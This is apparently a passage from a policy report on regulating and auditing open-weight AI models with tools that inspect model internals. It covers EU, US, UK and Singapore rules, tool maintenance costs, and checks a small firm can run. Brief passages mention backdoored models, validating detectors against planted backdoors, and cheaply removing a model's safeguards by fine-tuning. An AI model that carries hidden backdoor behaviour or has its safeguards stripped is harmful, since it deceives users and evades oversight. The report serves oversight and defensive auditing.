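The Commission can appoint outside experts from a standing list or from its scientific panel. It must consider any contracts those experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous year. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with leading AI companies, so the Commission may have to choose between independent experts and experienced ones.

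The output of a tool that examines a model's internals could count as evidence in such an evaluation, since the regulation expressly allows access to them. The regulation's rules on evaluations set no accuracy standard for these tools. Before a fine, however, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents they cite, with confidential parts removed. Its lawyers would ask for the tool's false positive rate, which is unknown for most current tools.

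In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the AI Act, so an alarming reading from an auditing tool would have to be evidence of a breach, such as a failure to assess a serious risk. The Act doesn't require approval before release. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the provider couldn't recall copies that other people had downloaded.

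Most derivatives fall outside these rules. According to *Navigating the AI Act*, by the consultancy BDO, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning and removing a model's safeguards both take a tiny fraction of that.

The EU amended the AI Act this summer through the Digital Omnibus. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also postponed duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Companies that use open-weight models for high-risk purposes such as hiring and credit scoring will therefore have longer to prepare. A third change gives companies more legal room to process personal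 data when they look for bias. This could help auditors of loan models, who may need to know applicants' ethnicity.

### United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The paper mentions no rule on internal tools, so the last column is an inference from how each bill organises testing.

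| Proposal | Who tests | Main power | Could an internal tool's output count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if the organisation chooses to use the tool |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release | Probably, as part of the case for or against approval |
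| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Probably, if the standards accept it |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act required large developers to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). An internal tool matters in such an audit mostly if the company's framework promises to use one. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, deals most directly with irreversible release because it would require approval beforehand. But an American licence requirement wouldn't stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights on a Chinese site.

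The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. At the current pace of releases, a developer could publish several generations of open weights in that time.

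Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill that expressly covered open-source release. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing one without taking part in the testing.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers existing laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

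It is less clear what those auditors would do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its third-party audits and procurement rules rely on methods that don't exist yet. Lawmakers can require an audit long before anyone can do it well, and auditors could end up using a tool with unknown error rates.

### The UK and Singapore

Britain and Singapore have mostly encouraged a voluntary market for AI testing. The British government's 2025 plan for third-party assurance focuses on auditors, with a code of ethics, a skills framework and a fund for new methods. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation publishes free testing software, and its 2025 pilot matched companies that use generative AI with outside testers, who mainly examined how finished applications behaved. Under either programme, an auditor could report results from a tool that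 examines a model's internals, but neither gives such evidence special legal weight. UK AISI has rated full-access audits as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, so it would probably be receptive to good tools.

### Would such duties discourage open release?

Developers and their customers worry that mandatory inspections would make open release too costly. The Business Software Alliance, which lobbies for software companies, says open-weight models benefit many industries, including by lowering costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In September, a House subcommittee approved a bill that would have the Commerce Department support the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*).

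The objection is strongest for small developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of a company costs at least $300,000, which a volunteer who fine-tunes models could not afford. Strict duties might also persuade larger developers to keep their weights private, and outsiders would then lose the access they need for independent audits.

Regulators could exempt small developers. The EU's systemic-risk duties depend mainly on training compute, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act used compute, revenue and spending. A company that can train a model with trillions of parameters can probably afford a few weeks of testing. Governments could also pay for the tests and promise an answer within, say, 30 days, so that a slow regulator couldn't block a release indefinitely. For derivatives, duties make more sense on the businesses that use them, since they know what the model is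 for and earn money from it.

These replies deal with most of the burden, but someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from a large model would still fall below any threshold based on compute or revenue. A threshold low enough to cover that person would also cover thousands of hobbyists. Testing the original model before release, with its safeguards removed, seems better.

### Who would build, maintain and check the tools

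A public laboratory such as UK AISI or CAISI can pay for work that has no customers, handle classified tests and keep a private set of faulty models. But it answers to a government, so other countries may doubt its choice of targets. A non-profit can move faster and publish its code, but it depends on donors and can't compel anyone to cooperate. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Capitol Releases, supported the July FRONTIER Act partly because federal third-party evaluation would help build capacity. Steady demand for such evaluation could make a non-profit less dependent on grants.

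A standards body is badly suited to maintaining software for models that come out every few weeks. The European Commission proposed postponing the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. But a standards body could specify how to validate a tool, including how many clean models and how many kinds of backdoor to test it on, because these requirements change slowly.

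A tool's builder shouldn't be the only judge of whether it works. It would be sensible for non-profits to build and maintain the tools, a standards body to write the validation rules, and public laboratories in several countries to test the tools on models the builders have never seen. Someone also has to archive old versions so that others can repeat past results, and tell users when a later test lowers a tool's measured accuracy.

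Most of the cost would be staff. A natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B needed roughly $1,700 of computing, so autoencoders for 20 models of that size would cost about $34,000. Four engineers at $250,000 each would cost $1 million a year. Models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would need far more computing, so a small non-profit might have to leave them to a public laboratory.

### What a small firm or an ordinary user can do today

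Businesses are turning to open-weight models for privacy, control and lower costs, but *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) warns that many aren't addressing the risks. A small firm can do some useful checks without a specialist.

The hardware needed depends on the model's size. Memory in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the bytes per weight, plus some working space. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 4 when compressed to half a byte, so the compressed version runs on many laptops. Qwen2.5-7B and its equally large verbalizer together need about 28 gigabytes and fit on one rented 80-gigabyte graphics card, which costs about $24 for an eight-hour day at $3 an hour. Llama-3.3-70B and its verbalizer need about 280 gigabytes, which takes four cards and costs $96 a day. Kimi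 K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 cards even when compressed, and it has no public verbalizer.

Running these tools takes a programmer who is comfortable with Python. Interpreting the output is harder, and a firm without experience could easily take an invented detail for a discovery. These steps are probably a better use of its first few days:

1. Download the model from its original developer, in the safetensors format, and compare the file's fingerprint with the published one.
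2. Write 100 test cases from the firm's real work. If the model passes them all, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 3%.
3. Repeat some cases with only a name or the language changed, and look for differences in treatment.
4. For a derivative, run the same cases through the original model and investigate where the answers differ.
5. Keep the model away from passwords, payments and the open internet unless its job requires them.

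The last step limits the damage from a backdoor that all the tests missed.

Someone with no programming experience can explore the internals of several small models on Neuronpedia's website. This is a good way to learn, but it won't show whether a particular download is safe. A person who uses a model only through an app has to depend on the company that runs it.
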